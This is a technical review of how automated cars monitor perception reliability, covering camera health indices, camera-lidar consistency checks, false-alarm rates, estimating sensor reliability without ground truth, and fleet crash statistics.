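The net that Borth and colleagues use also includes fog, image noise, the electronics and the detector itself. In one of their cases, the camera detects too few pedestrians although the rain is moderate and an inspection has ruled out heavy scratching. Earlier experiments showed that the detector normally works once contrast reaches 20 on a scale of 100. According to the net, more than 53% of the images probably fall short of the expected signal-to-noise ratio, which suggests a problem in the lens or the signal processing. If image quality had been as expected, the same low detection rate would have suggested a problem in the detector.

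A car can't measure its detection rate directly because it doesn't know how many pedestrians there were. Borth and colleagues use later detections to check for earlier misses. A pedestrian whom the camera detects at 10 metres was usually also in view at 20 metres, so the software can check whether the camera detected the person then. Repeated late detections in good conditions indicate a problem. The method leaves out anyone the camera never detected. A slower check compares vehicles. If one car starts counting fewer pedestrians than others on the same roads, the fault is probably in that car.

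A lens that deteriorates in spring may show no drop in performance because the weather is improving at the same time. Borth and colleagues calibrated the detector's part of the net on simulated scenes, so its probabilities may be inaccurate for real cameras.

A misaligned camera produces a sharp image, so checking contrast does not detect the problem. A camera turned by one degree places a car 91 metres away about 1.6 metres to one side, almost half a lane. Unlike the effect of rain, this error keeps the same direction on every trip and grows in proportion to distance, so a lasting offset between camera and lidar positions is good evidence of misalignment. Ferreira and colleagues also mention a method that compares the movement of road features in the image with the vehicle's motion measured by its inertial sensors.

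### A health index from one camera image

Aher (2026), in *Safety-Critical Camera Reliability Monitoring for ADAS via Degradation-Aware Uncertainty Pattern Analysis*, describes a sensor health monitor that needs only one colour image. Tesla's degradation detector, the subject of a US investigation, has a similar purpose. Aher's network estimates the presence and severity of twelve kinds of degradation, among them fog, rain, glare, motion blur and lens occlusion. It also produces a map of the unreliable parts of the image and a health index between 0 and 1:

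*H* = ∏ (1 − *s_i*)^*k_i*

Here *s_i* is the severity of degradation *i* on a scale from 0 to 1, and the exponent *k_i* is a risk weight. The weight is 1.84 for lens occlusion, 1.30 for fog and 0.76 for image compression. Fog with a severity of 0.3 gives an index of 0.63, and lens occlusion of the same severity gives 0.52. Because the formula multiplies the terms, one severe degradation can bring the index close to zero even if there are no others. Aher calls values below 0.9 degraded and values below 0.6 critical, and advises each manufacturer to set its own limits.

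The map makes the warning more specific by letting the software calculate a reliability score for each detected object. The software averages the uncertainty inside the object's box and subtracts the average from 1. A pedestrian seen through a patch of mud on the lens then gets a low score, while a car in the clean part of the image keeps a high one.

Real images do not come with a known severity of fog or dirt, so Aher trained the monitor on clear KITTI images to which software had added one or two artificial effects. The software used estimated depth to make distant objects fade more in fog. On such images, the predicted index differed from the correct one by 0.064 on average, compared with 0.124 for a simpler network. But the correct index was calculated with the same formula, using weights that Aher chose, so the small error shows that the network learned the formula but does not show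 that the formula measures risk.

The early-warning test is more informative. Aher increased each degradation in steps and recorded the severity at which the index fell below 0.8 and the severity at which YOLOv8n, a small camera detector, lost 20% of its accuracy. The lead is the difference between the two. The correlation shows how closely the index followed the detector's accuracy.

| Degradation | Lead, in severity units | Correlation with accuracy |
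|---|---|---|
| Compression | 0.90 | 0.70 |
| Snow | 0.70 | 0.93 |
| Fog | 0.50 | 0.95 |
| Lens occlusion | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| Rain | 0.30 | 0.99 |
| Low light | 0.30 | 0.99 |
| Motion blur | 0.10 | 0.98 |

The average lead was 0.47, compared with 0.19 for an out-of-distribution detector based on clean images. Three standard measures of image quality and the average confidence of YOLOv8n gave no warning before the detector failed, although confidence correlated with accuracy at 0.90.

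The time that a lead in severity units gives the car depends on how quickly conditions worsen. If fog thickens evenly from clear to maximum severity over 200 metres, a lead of 0.5 corresponds to 100 metres of travel. For a car at 100 km/h, that is just enough to slow gently to 72 km/h, as calculated earlier. If the fog thickens over 20 metres, the car has only 10 metres, or about a third of a second. A splash of mud may give no lead at all.

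Some of the lead may also come from the monitor warning too readily. The severity scale ends at 1, so a lead of 0.9 for compression means the warning came at a severity of 0.1 or less. At that severity, the formula gives an index of at least 0.92, which counts as healthy. Five types of degradation, including sensor noise and defocus, never reduced the detector's accuracy by as much as 20%, yet the monitor warned in all five. Aher's tables contain no false-alarm rate for clean images, which a manufacturer would need before using the monitor.

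In real photographs from the DAWN dataset, the monitor identified fog, rain and snow with a balanced accuracy of 84.2%, so training on artificial weather carries over to some extent. The severity index could not be checked on these photographs because they have no measured severity. The monitor takes 2.3 milliseconds per image on a powerful desktop graphics card. It does not cover misalignment, dead pixels or ageing, and because it uses single images, it cannot tell lasting dirt from an object that briefly blocks the view.

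### Comparing detectors inside a safe zone

*Connected Dependability Cage* (Aslam, Habib and colleagues, 2026) looks for errors in the lists of detected objects instead of the image. It runs several perception models side by side and compares their results, but only within a zone around the vehicle. The zone grows with speed and braking distance and bends with the steering angle. Without it, the monitor would raise alarms about distant objects that one sensor can detect and another cannot.

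Aslam, Buragohain and colleagues (2024), in *A Method for the Runtime Validation of AI-based Environment Perception*, set out an earlier version of the comparison in detail:

1. The monitor calculates the zone and removes all objects outside it from the camera list and the lidar list.
2. If both lists are now empty, it reports that they are consistent.
3. Otherwise it compares each camera object with each lidar object by class, distance, width and height. Two objects match if every difference is below a threshold taken from a hazard analysis.
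4. If an object has found no match by the end of a time limit, the monitor reports an inconsistency. The time limit is necessary because the two sensors deliver data at different rates.

The 2024 tests used a stationary model car at one-eighth scale. A wooden figure that only one sensor could detect caused an alarm inside the zone and none outside it. A traffic light that both sensors detected caused no alarm.

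For the 2026 version, the researchers drove a Volkswagen ID.3 in a car park. They placed a box on the road with a picture of a car on it. The camera model classified the picture as a truck, while the lidar model assigned no class to the few points it received. When the box entered the zone, the monitor reported the mismatch and triggered an emergency stop. The design calls for a majority vote among several models, but two models that disagree cannot produce a majority, so the monitor could detect an error but not identify which model had made it.

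A second part, the anomaly monitor, uses out-of-distribution detection on the camera image. It flagged a person lying on the road, a posture missing from the training data, and the car stopped. After the researchers retrained the perception model with the recording, the model recognised the person in the same scene and the monitor no longer raised an alarm. This shows that the chain from alarm to recording to retraining works, but not whether the model would recognise a different person lying on a different road.

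When the anomaly monitor raises an alarm, the system is designed to switch to simpler perception, which groups lidar points and classifies the groups by fixed size rules. Aslam and colleagues have not yet tested this switch. They also don't report detection or false-alarm rates or compare the monitor with others, so their tests show that the approach can work but not how reliably.

### Scoring a monitor by hazards caught and availability lost

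Salvi, Trapp and Weiss (2025), in *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving*, built a monitor that predicts perception reliability from the driving conditions alone. It uses eight inputs: weather, road type, time of day, brightness, clearness, contrast, and two yes-or-no values for blur and low contrast. They ran the camera detector YOLOv5x6 on BDD100K images and recorded whether it missed an object. They then used an algorithm to sort 6,127 training images into ten groups, each with similar conditions.

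The groups are fuzzy, meaning that an image can belong to each of them to some degree. For conditions *o* and a group with a typical example *p* and a width σ, the degree of membership is

μ = 1 / (1 + ‖*o* − *p*‖²/σ²)

so it is 1 at the typical example and one half at a distance of σ. Each group has a rule that predicts reliable or unreliable perception. Two groups came out as unreliable. One was a very dark image of a city street on a clear night, and the other was a city street under an overcast sky by day. Engineers can read such rules and exclude the conditions from the operational design domain (ODD), which they could not do with the internal values of a neural network.

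The eight remaining groups were more reliable than the others, but Salvi and colleagues still put their rate of missed objects at 23% per frame. Assuming a stopped car every 500 metres and a speed of 40 km/h, they calculated 0.00051 dangerous misses per frame, or about 18 an hour at ten frames a second. They treat every dangerous miss as a crash, which is deliberately pessimistic, but the result is far too high to support a safety claim.

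The test of the monitor used three measures that Guérin and colleagues had proposed for this purpose. Safety gain is the percentage of frames in which perception is wrong and the monitor raises an alarm. Residual hazard is the percentage in which perception is wrong and the monitor raises no alarm. Availability cost is the percentage in which perception is right but the monitor raises an alarm anyway. The comparison also included standard classifiers trained on the same conditions and a generator of random alarms.

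| Monitor | Any missed object: gain | Residual | Cost | Hazardous miss: gain | Residual | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random alarms | 20.2 | 19.4 | 23.6 | 0.15 | 0.23 | 43.1 |
| Naive Bayes | 18.5 | 29.0 | 20.8 | 0.22 | 0.35 | 39.1 |
| Decision tree | 19.3 | 22.1 | 20.6 | 0.11 | 0.38 | 39.6 |
| Neural network | 3.3 | 44.2 | 5.0 | 0.48 | 0.09 | 76.9 |
| Fuzzy monitor | 1.8 | 39.7 | 1.4 | 0.00 | 0.50 | 3.2 |

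The fuzzy monitor reduced availability the least, mainly because it seldom raised an alarm. It caught about 4% of the frames with a missed object. Its alarms were correct 55% of the time, but perception was wrong in 41% of all frames, so an alarm added little information.

The fuzzy monitor caught none of the hazardous misses, in which the detector overlooked a car directly ahead. A monitor that never raised an alarm would have had the same safety gain without reducing availability. The neural network caught about 85% of the hazardous misses, but only by raising false alarms in 77% of frames. Salvi and colleagues conclude that their monitor improves safety while preserving availability, but these figures do not support that conclusion. They attribute the low gain to the monitor working only in conditions already selected as reliable. That may be part of the reason, but half a percent of the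 frames still contained a hazard that it could have caught.

The monitors in this comparison were also probably not all tested on the same frames. Gain and residual hazard should add up to the share of frames in which perception was wrong, which would be the same for every monitor if the frames were the same. In the table, the sum for missed objects ranges from 39.6% to 47.5%. In addition, only about a dozen images contain hazardous misses, which is too few to rank the monitors.

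Many studies use more general scores. Ferreira and colleagues list one such score, the share of errors a monitor catches when it accepts 95% of the good inputs. At ten frames a second, rejecting the other 5% would mean 1,800 false alarms an hour. Ferreira and colleagues recommend testing monitors in the complete system, for example by running the same simulated drives with and without the monitor and counting the collisions avoided and the unnecessary interventions.

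### Why most alarms are false

Suppose that perception is badly wrong in 1 frame out of 10,000. A monitor detects 99% of the bad frames and raises a false alarm in 1% of the good ones. In 10,000 frames, it will raise 0.99 true alarms on average and 9,999 × 0.01 = 99.99 false ones. The share of alarms that are true is

0.99 / (0.99 + 99.99) = 0.98%

or about 1 in 100. At ten frames a second, an hour of driving has 36,000 frames, of which 3.6 are bad. The monitor raises about 360 false alarms in that hour, one every ten seconds.

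A better detection rate would hardly help, because even if the monitor detected every bad frame, about 99% of its alarms would still be false. For half of the alarms to be true, the false-alarm rate would have to fall from 1 in 100 to about 1 in 10,000.

This problem is hard to see in test sets because they contain so many errors. If half the frames in a test are bad, 99% of the same monitor's alarms are true. In the test set that Salvi and colleagues used, perception was wrong in about two frames out of five, so results from test sets like it reveal little about how often drivers would get false alarms. A false alarm also matters more if the vehicle responds with an emergency stop than if it slightly increases its following distance.

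### What filtering over time gains and costs

A monitor can wait for several alarms in a row before it reports a problem. If false alarms in successive frames were independent, three in a row would have a probability of 0.01³, or one in a million, and the 360 false alarms an hour would fall to about one every 28 hours. Waiting for the third frame adds a delay of 0.2 seconds, in which a car at 100 km/h travels less than 6 metres.

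Successive frames are not independent, though. If low sun causes a false alarm in one frame, it will probably cause another in the next. Suppose 80% of false alarms are followed by another. The 360 false alarms an hour then come in 72 runs averaging five frames, and 64% of the runs last at least three frames, so the filter would still let through 46 false alarms an hour. To get below one an hour, it would have to wait for 21 alarms in a row. This takes two seconds, in which the car travels 56 metres.

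Filtering also removes true alarms that last only a frame or two. This is usually acceptable, because the tracker can bridge short gaps. In an example from Salvi and colleagues, the tracker loses a stopped car after nine missed detections in a row, and after five more a crash is unavoidable. At ten frames a second, that leaves 1.4 seconds from the first miss for the monitor to report the problem and the car to react. A filter of three to five frames fits into that time, but one of 21 frames does not.

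Developers can shorten the delay by using different filters for different causes. Lens dirt and camera misalignment develop slowly or persist, so the monitor can collect evidence for minutes. When there is a disagreement about an object inside the braking distance, the monitor must decide within a few frames, and the manufacturer has to accept more false alarms in these cases.

### When the monitor and the network fail together

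A monitor is little use if it fails in the same situations as the network it checks. This can easily happen because the two often use the same sensors and learn from the same data. In the fog bank, a car at 100 km/h needs a zone of at least 91 metres, its stopping distance. If fog keeps both the camera model and the lidar model from detecting the stationary car, both lists are empty, and the procedure from 2024 classifies them as consistent. In the model-car tests, both models also used the same type of detector, and the distances in both lists seem to have come from the same lidar camera.

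Shared conditions can do a lot of damage even if the two models have nothing else in common. Suppose that a camera model and a lidar model each miss 2% of objects in clear air and 80% in fog, and that 2% of the driving takes place in fog. Each model then misses 3.6% of objects overall. If the misses were independent, both models would miss the same object in 0.13% of cases. In fact they would do so in

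0.98 × 0.02² + 0.02 × 0.80² = 1.3%

of cases, about ten times as often. Nearly all of these joint misses occur in fog.

A monitor doesn't have to detect an object to warn that the detector might miss it. Aher's monitor uses the same camera as the detector, but it only has to recognise that the image is foggy, which is easier in thick fog. Aher trained it without the detector's outputs, so it did not learn the detector's mistakes. This approach helps with degraded images, but not when the image is clear and the detector misses an ordinary pedestrian.

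Designers can also make the two more different. Radar keeps working in most fog, so including it in the comparison could expose the empty lists. The fallback in the Connected Dependability Cage uses fixed rules instead of a trained network, so the two no longer share training data, but the fallback still needs a working lidar. Comparing results by radio adds sensors in other places, where the fog may be thinner or the pedestrian may not be hidden behind a van. But if the other vehicles run the same software, they may make the same mistake.

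Complete separation has disadvantages too. Ferreira and colleagues point out that a monitor that examines only the input has difficulty predicting a particular network's errors, whereas the network's internal values contain useful information about them. They also note that two networks trained on the same data may learn different features. An autoencoder may therefore rebuild an image well even when the detector cannot interpret it. The best combination is probably one monitor with access to the network's internal values and another that uses a different sensor.

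To measure how independent two monitors are, developers have to count how often both fail on the same labelled example, separately for each condition. They can multiply the monitors' individual error rates to estimate the joint failure rate only if those counts support it. Joint failures are rare in ordinary driving, so a test needs many examples from fog, darkness and heavy rain, where such failures are most likely.

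## Estimating reliability from fleet data

A camera and a lidar seldom miss the same object, so a test fleet with labelled recordings may record only a few cases where both fail. Customers' cars drive much further, but their data is unlabelled. Manufacturers try to use this data to estimate how often perception makes an error and how often harmful events, mainly crashes, occur. Perception errors are hard to count because, without labels, they look like any other data. Crashes are easy to recognise but so rare that even a large fleet may take years to record enough of them. Neither rate can substitute for the other, because most perception errors cause no harm, and another driver can still hit a car that perceives everything correctly.

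### What two sensors can reveal

Suppose a camera and a radar both cover the lane between 20 and 60 metres ahead, and every half second each sensor reports whether there is an object in this zone. *Absicherung der Umfeldwahrnehmung von hoch- und vollautomatisierten Fahrzeugen* (Berk, Schubert and colleagues, 2018) uses such yes-or-no reports to describe each sensor by two probabilities. The probability of detection, *d*, is the chance that the sensor reports an object when one is there, and the probability of false alarm, *f*, is the chance that it reports one when the zone is empty. An hour contains 7,200 half seconds, so a false-alarm probability of one in a million gives 0.0072 false alarms an hour on a mostly empty road, or one every 139 hours.

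Without reference truth, engineers can observe only how often the sensors agree and disagree. Let π be the share of time in which the zone contains an object. If the two sensors make their errors independently once the truth is fixed, then

P(both report) = π*d*₁*d*₂ + (1 − π)*f*₁*f*₂

P(only the camera reports) = π*d*₁(1 − *d*₂) + (1 − π)*f*₁(1 − *f*₂)

P(only the radar reports) = π(1 − *d*₁)*d*₂ + (1 − π)(1 − *f*₁)*f*₂

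The fourth frequency, with no report from either sensor, adds no information because all four must sum to 1. That leaves three observed frequencies for five unknowns: π, two detection probabilities and two false-alarm probabilities. Doctors face the same problem when no test for a disease is fully reliable. *True versus Apparent Malaria Infection Prevalence* (Speybroeck, Praet and colleagues, 2011) counts equations and unknowns in the same way.

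Suppose both sensors report an object 41% of the time, each reports alone 9% of the time, and neither reports in the remaining 41%. At least three explanations fit these figures exactly.

| Zone contains an object | Each sensor detects | Each sensor's false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| 50% of the time | 90% | 10% |
| 61% of the time | 82% | 0% |
| 39% of the time | 100% | 18% |

The sensors in the second row miss almost a fifth of all objects, while those in the third row miss none. The engineers know only that the two sensors disagreed in 18% of the half seconds, so at least one was wrong each time.

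Two sensors can be enough to estimate reliability if engineers observe them on two roads with different amounts of traffic. This gives six frequencies for six unknowns, provided that each sensor performs equally well on both roads. Speybroeck and colleagues doubt the same assumption for medical tests, whose accuracy varies with season and laboratory. The assumption seems no safer for a camera used on both a dark country road and a lit city street.

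### How a third sensor closes the gap

Three sensors produce eight patterns of reports, whose frequencies sum to one, so seven of them can vary freely. There are also seven unknowns: π and two probabilities for each sensor. If the sensors' errors are independent given the truth, engineers can solve for the unknowns directly.

They first calculate the share of time *m_i* in which sensor *i* reports an object, and the covariance *c_ij*, which is the share in which sensors *i* and *j* both report minus *m_i* · *m_j*. Writing δ*_i* for *d_i* − *f_i*, the model gives

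*c_ij* = π(1 − π) δ*_i* δ*_j*

for each pair. For all three sensors together, the average product of their deviations from *m*₁, *m*₂ and *m*₃ is

*t* = π(1 − π)(1 − 2π) δ₁δ₂δ₃.

Squaring *t* and dividing by the three covariances removes every δ:

*t*² / (*c*₁₂*c*₁₃*c*₂₃) = (1 − 2π)² / (π(1 − π))

The left side contains only observed quantities, so the equation yields π. The other parameters follow from δ₁² = *c*₁₂*c*₁₃ / (*c*₂₃π(1 − π)), *d*₁ = *m*₁ + (1 − π)δ₁ and *f*₁ = *m*₁ − πδ₁, and likewise for the other sensors.

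Suppose the camera reports an object 19.8% of the time, the radar 19.6% and the lidar 20.0%. These shares make the sensors look equally good, but the lidar can be identified as the weakest because it agrees least with the other two. The covariances are 0.1324 for camera and radar, 0.1128 for camera and lidar, and 0.1056 for radar and lidar, and *t* is 0.0596. The ratio is then 2.25, which gives π = 20%. It follows that the camera detects 95% of objects with 1% false alarms, the radar 90% with 2%, and the lidar 80% with 5%.

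The solution assumes that each sensor reports more often when an object is there than when the zone is empty. Without this assumption, the reverse solution, in which every report means an empty road, would fit the data equally well. The solution also relies heavily on the sensors' errors being independent. The following table shows what happens if errors may depend on each other in any way, based on the counts that Speybroeck and colleagues give for medical tests.

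| Sensors | Observed frequencies | Unknowns with independent errors | Unknowns with unrestricted dependence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 | 5 | 7 |
| 3 | 7 | 7 | 15 |
| 4 | 15 | 9 | 31 |
| 5 | 31 | 11 | 63 |

If the dependence between sensors is unrestricted, the unknowns outnumber the frequencies however many sensors the car has. Engineers must then add information, for instance by assuming a simple form of dependence or a plausible range for each probability. Such ranges can be wrong. In the malaria study, experts put the sensitivity of microscopy, which corresponds to a sensor's detection probability, at 70% or more. That range conflicted with the data from Vietnam, so the researchers had to reduce its lower limit to 40%.

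### The Bayesian method and its assumptions

Berk and colleagues turned this idea into a method for customer cars with ordinary sensors. It estimates a range for each probability instead of a single solution, and it can include dependence between sensors. It works as follows:

1. Software matches the objects reported by the different sensors and converts them into yes-or-no data. For this step, Kryda, Qiu and colleagues (2021), in *Associating sensor data and reference truth labels*, track the objects over time and then use a clustering algorithm to group tracks that lie close together.
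2. For each moment, the software records which sensors reported an object. Three sensors give eight possible patterns.
3. A statistical model assigns each pattern *y* the probability π · P(*y* | object) + (1 − π) · P(*y* | no object). The two conditional probabilities depend on each sensor's *d* and *f* and on extra parameters for shared errors.
4. Bayes' theorem combines these probabilities with a starting distribution for the unknowns. The result is a posterior distribution, which shows how plausible each value of *d* and *f* is after the observations.

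The sensors must cover the same zone, and their detections must be matched correctly. If the radar places a car three metres too far away, just outside the zone, the software may record a position error as a miss. Detection probabilities must also stay roughly constant within a dataset, so data from fog and clear air need separate estimates. Above all, the assumed form of dependence must be correct.

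*Reliability Assessment of Safety-Critical Sensor Information* (Berk, Schubert and colleagues, 2019) tests the approach on synthetic data, for which the truth is known. The approach recovered the correct reliabilities when the model described the dependence adequately. The main difficulty, according to the paper, is checking the model without the reference truth that the approach is supposed to replace.

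### Results on real recordings

*Validating an Approach to Assess Sensor Perception Reliabilities Without Ground Truth* (Kryda, Berk and colleagues, 2021) tested the method on real data from a zone that five sensors covered. A high-resolution lidar and human labellers supplied the reference truth. The estimated reliabilities were of the same order of magnitude as the true ones but did not match them exactly.

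An estimate with a stable error could still show that one car's radar has become worse than the rest of the fleet's, but it is much less useful for a safety argument. If each sensor's true miss rate is three times the estimate, and two independent sensors must both miss an object to cause harm, the joint miss rate is nine times as high as calculated.

Kryda, Qiu and colleagues (2023) used Waymo's public dataset in a follow-up, *Redundant Sensor-Based Perception Sensor Reliability Estimation from Field Tests without Reference Truth*. They obtained close estimates with some software settings but not with others, and could identify the good settings because they had labels to compare with. A manufacturer without labels would get different estimates from different settings and could not tell which to trust, so it would need to label at least a sample of the fleet data and tune the method on that.

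### When sensors fail for the same reason

Suppose two sensors each miss 1 object in 1,000. If the misses are independent, both sensors miss the same object once in a million. Now suppose that a shared cause, such as spray from a lorry, blinds both sensors for 1 object in 10,000, and that all their other misses are independent. Each sensor still misses 1 in 1,000 overall. But the joint miss rate is now

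0.0001 + 0.9999 × 0.0009² ≈ 0.0001,

or about 1 in 10,000, a hundred times the earlier figure. Testing each sensor separately would never reveal the difference.

The smaller the individual error rates are, the more a slight dependence between sensors multiplies the system's error rate. Berk, Kroll and colleagues (2017) calculated this effect in *Bayesian Test Design for Reliability Assessments of Safety-Relevant Environment Sensors* for three identical sensors, each with one safety-relevant error in 10 million hours. The system fails if at least two of the three err in the same 0.05-second measurement cycle. With independent errors, its error rate would be 4.2 × 10⁻¹⁹ per hour. With a correlation of only 0.00001, it rises to about 3 × 10⁻¹², roughly seven million times as high. For rare errors, the correlation is close to the chance that a second sensor errs when the first one does. That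 chance is therefore about one in 100,000 here, compared with about one in 700 billion if the errors were independent.

Comparing sensors can't reveal a cause that blinds all of them. Suppose the zone contains an object 20% of the time, and fog makes every sensor behave as if the road were empty for 5% of those objects. The sensors then produce exactly the same patterns as in a zone that contains an object 19% of the time and has no fog, so more data wouldn't distinguish the two situations. An analysis that assumes independent sensor errors would put the camera's detection probability at 95% when the real figure is about 90%. The on-board consistency checks described earlier can't detect such a cause either.

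Statistical checks don't help much with partial dependence either. In *Detecting departures from the conditional independence assumption in diagnostic latent class models*, Okkaoglu, Welton and Jones (2024) simulated 504,000 datasets for four medical tests, two of which tended to miss the same patients. They fitted a model that wrongly assumed independence, then applied three common checks. The checks detected a problem in 65 to 74% of cases, but they identified the dependent pair in only 10 to 12% and wrongly pointed to the two independent tests in 50 to 65%. The model also overestimated the sensitivity of the dependent tests by a median of 9 percentage points, probably because frequent agreement counts as evidence of accuracy when tests are assumed to be independent. Such a model could similarly overestimate the reliability of a camera and a lidar that fail in the same fog, and the checks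 could lead an engineer to investigate the radar instead.

Dependence between sensor errors also determines how much redundancy can reduce the test driving a manufacturer needs. Berk and colleagues start from a hypothetical target of one error in a billion hours. Proving this by driving the complete system would take about 2 billion hours without an error. If the fusion software accepts an object only when two of three sensors confirm it, and the sensors err independently, each sensor could make an error about every 650 hours and the system would still meet the target. About 1,000 hours of testing would be enough to check that rate.

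The saving is sensitive to small changes in their assumptions. If an error in one sensor coincides with an error in any given other sensor 1% of the time, at least two of the three err together about 3% as often as a single sensor errs. Each sensor can then make only about one error in 30 million hours, and the test takes about 57 million hours. Berk and colleagues argue that radar, cameras and lidar should depend on each other only weakly because they use different physical principles. This is plausible, but the 1% overlap assumed here is already a weak dependence.

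*Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help to Test for Super-Human Automated Driving Performance?* (Gottschalk, Rottmann and Saltagic, 2021) gives another reason for caution. In its experiments, neural networks with the same recognition task tended to make errors on the same inputs even when they had separate training data and designs. Giving the networks different views of an object reduced the overlap further, but not enough to achieve the full saving in test data.

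Test driving cannot easily prove that the dependence between sensor failures is low enough. A shared cause that makes two sensors fail must itself occur less than once in a billion hours, and confirming this by counting occurrences would again take 2 billion hours of driving. The manufacturer therefore has to support the claim of independence with physical reasoning and targeted tests in fog, spray and low sun. A few joint failures in fleet data can refute that claim, but fleet data cannot prove it.

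### Miles without a crash

For harmful events, the simplest evidence is the distance a fleet has driven without one. If events occur independently at a constant rate λ per mile, the number of events in *n* miles follows a Poisson distribution, and the probability of none is exp(−λ*n*). Setting this to 5% gives

λ = −ln(0.05)/*n* = 2.996/*n* ≈ 3/*n*.

If a fleet drives *n* miles without an event, the upper limit on its event rate at 95% confidence is 3/*n* per mile. If the true rate were higher, fewer than 5% of drives of that length would end without an event. After 10 million miles without a death, for instance, the limit is 30 deaths per 100 million miles.

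Kalra and Paddock (2016) applied this calculation to automated vehicles in *Driving to Safety*. American drivers had a rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, so the required distance is 3/(1.09 × 10⁻⁸), or about 275 million miles without a death. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 mph would need 12.5 years to cover that distance. The test would show only that the vehicles are no worse than human drivers. If one death occurred during the test, the required distance would grow to 435 million miles.

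A 95% confidence level doesn't mean that the fleet has a 95% probability of being safe. Berk and colleagues illustrate this with a test that passes 5% of unsafe systems and half of safe ones. If 20% of the systems tested are safe, safe systems that pass make up 10% of all those tested, and unsafe ones that pass make up 4%. Almost 30% of the systems that pass are therefore unsafe.

Their Bayesian alternative gives the probability that engineers want, but it needs a starting distribution for the error rate. A flat distribution again gives 3/*n*. They prefer Jeffreys' prior, a standard choice when there is no earlier knowledge, which gives 1.92/*n*. They call it conservative because it initially gives the target almost no chance of being met, yet it requires 36% less test driving than the flat distribution. When the data contain no events, the result therefore depends noticeably on the choice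 of starting distribution, which few readers of a safety report would think to question.

### Conservative Bayesian inference

Before the fleet drives, engineers usually have test results, design reviews and experience with earlier versions, but not enough evidence to justify a complete probability distribution. Conservative Bayesian inference needs only one or two statements from them and uses the least favourable distribution that agrees with those statements. Zhao, Salako and colleagues applied it to automated vehicles in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020).

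Suppose engineers believe with probability θ that the fatality rate is at most ε, their design goal, and they want to show that it is at most *p*, a higher limit. The worst distribution puts all of θ exactly at ε, because an even lower rate would explain a fatality-free record better. It puts the rest just above *p*, where a system that fails the requirement is most likely to have produced the same record. After *n* miles without a death, the probability of meeting the limit is therefore at least

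θ exp(−ε*n*) / (θ exp(−ε*n*) + (1 − θ) exp(−*pn*)).

Here *p* is the human rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, and ε is a tenth of *p*. To reach 95% confidence, the fleet must drive the following distance without a death.

| Initial belief that the goal is met | Miles needed |
|---|---|
| 10% | 524 million |
| 50% | 300 million |
| 90% | 76 million |

Good evidence from before release can thus reduce the required distance considerably, while sceptical engineers need more than Kalra and Paddock's 275 million miles. A regulator can also see exactly which belief to challenge. But engineers may be wrong to put θ at 90%, and the method doesn't check where that number came from.

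After the first death, the guaranteed probability drops to zero, because the least favourable distribution can put θ at a rate of zero, which the death has ruled out. To avoid this, engineers have to state the lowest rate they consider achievable.

### What a software update does to the evidence

All these calculations assume that the system stays the same. If a fleet drives 2 million miles a week and receives new software every four weeks, each version covers 8 million miles. Even with no deaths, the 3/*n* limit for that version is 37.5 deaths per 100 million miles, about 34 times the human rate. An assessor who restarts the count at every update would never reach a useful conclusion about fatalities.

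Adding up the miles driven by all versions makes the reliability estimate look better, but the estimate then describes an average of past systems. If the latest version is worse, its few million miles hardly affect the total. A manufacturer can reuse some of the earlier evidence by arguing that the update did not make the system less reliable. Suppose engineers are 95% sure that the old version met the limit and 90% sure that the new one is no worse. The chance that they are wrong about either is at most 5% + 10%, so they can be at least 85% sure that the new version meets the limit. But after several such updates, little confidence would remain without new evidence.

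The strength of the "no worse" claim depends on the change. A new map of one street affects little, whereas retraining the detector can alter its errors everywhere. The manufacturer could run both versions on the same recordings and examine every object that only the old one detected. In their 2018 article, Berk and colleagues say they have not fully solved how to treat system changes mathematically.

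### Comparing like roads and weather

The overall error rate depends on where and when the vehicles drive. Berk and colleagues write the average rate as a weighted sum, λ = Σ *p_i*λ*_i*, where *p_i* is the share of driving in condition *i* and λ*_i* is the error rate in that condition. In their example region, the weather is sunny 65% of the time, rainy 15%, cloudy 15% and snowy 5%, and test hours follow the same proportions.

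Suppose a sensor makes 50 errors per 1,000 hours in snow and one per 1,000 hours in all other weather. In a region where snow accounts for 5% of driving hours, the average is 3.45 errors per 1,000 hours, but a fleet in a snow-free city would measure 1. Choosing which recordings to keep can further distort the share of each weather condition in the data.

Comparisons with human drivers have the same problem. Suppose people have 0.5 injury crashes per million miles on motorways and 3 on city streets, and drive 60% of their miles on motorways. Their average is 1.5. A robotaxi fleet that drives only on city streets and has 2.4 injury crashes per million miles would look 60% worse than human drivers, though its rate is 20% lower than theirs on city streets.

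*Automated Vehicle Safety Assurance* (Perren, Reed and colleagues, 2022), a report for the UK Department for Transport, recommends splitting the data by such conditions and adjusting for exposure to risk. It also notes that there are hardly any comparable human data for events less serious than a crash, and suggests collecting them from ordinary cars with cameras and recorders. However, splitting the data leaves fewer miles and crashes in each group. A fleet with 20 crashes in total may have none on wet roads at night, and the 3/*n* limit for those few miles will be very high.

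### Indicators that give earlier evidence

Because crashes are rare, engineers also count events that should precede them. A safety performance indicator is a measured quantity with a threshold. Crossing the threshold shows that a claim may be false in the safety case, which is the manufacturer's structured argument that the vehicle is safe enough. Perren and colleagues distinguish lagging indicators, such as collisions per million miles, from leading indicators, which count near misses and traffic violations.

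Time to collision, a common measure of a near miss, is the gap to an object divided by the closing speed. A car 15 metres from an obstacle and approaching it at 10 m/s has 1.5 seconds left. An indicator might be the number of times per 1,000 km that this value falls below 1.5 seconds. For perception, engineers could count how often a tracked vehicle inside the braking distance disappears from the object list and then reappears.

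Suppose the manufacturer claims in the safety case that this happens at most once in 10,000 km. Over 100,000 km, the fleet should then record no more than 10 cases on average. A count of 11 or 12 could easily be due to chance, but if the true rate is exactly as claimed, 16 or more cases will occur in only about 5% of such periods. The manufacturer could therefore set the threshold at 16. If an update doubles the true rate, the count has an 84% chance of reaching the threshold. Detecting a doubled crash rate with the same reliability, starting from one crash per million km, would take 10 million km, which is 100 times the distance this indicator needs.

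*Continuous Improvement of Driving Automation* (Selva Kumar, 2024), a master's thesis at Delft University of Technology, tested a set of such indicators in a driving simulator. Its framework follows UL 4600, a safety standard for autonomous products. Two automated driving programs ran side by side, and the indicators compared, among other things, the number of objects each program detected and the paths they planned. The indicators helped identify hazards such as driving too close to the car ahead, but they also produced false alarms and missed some hazards. In one scene, the object count crossed its threshold because one program had detected objects on the pavement. In another, both programs missed a bicycle, which comparing their counts would not reveal. Selva Kumar concludes that engineers must tune the thresholds to the particular system.

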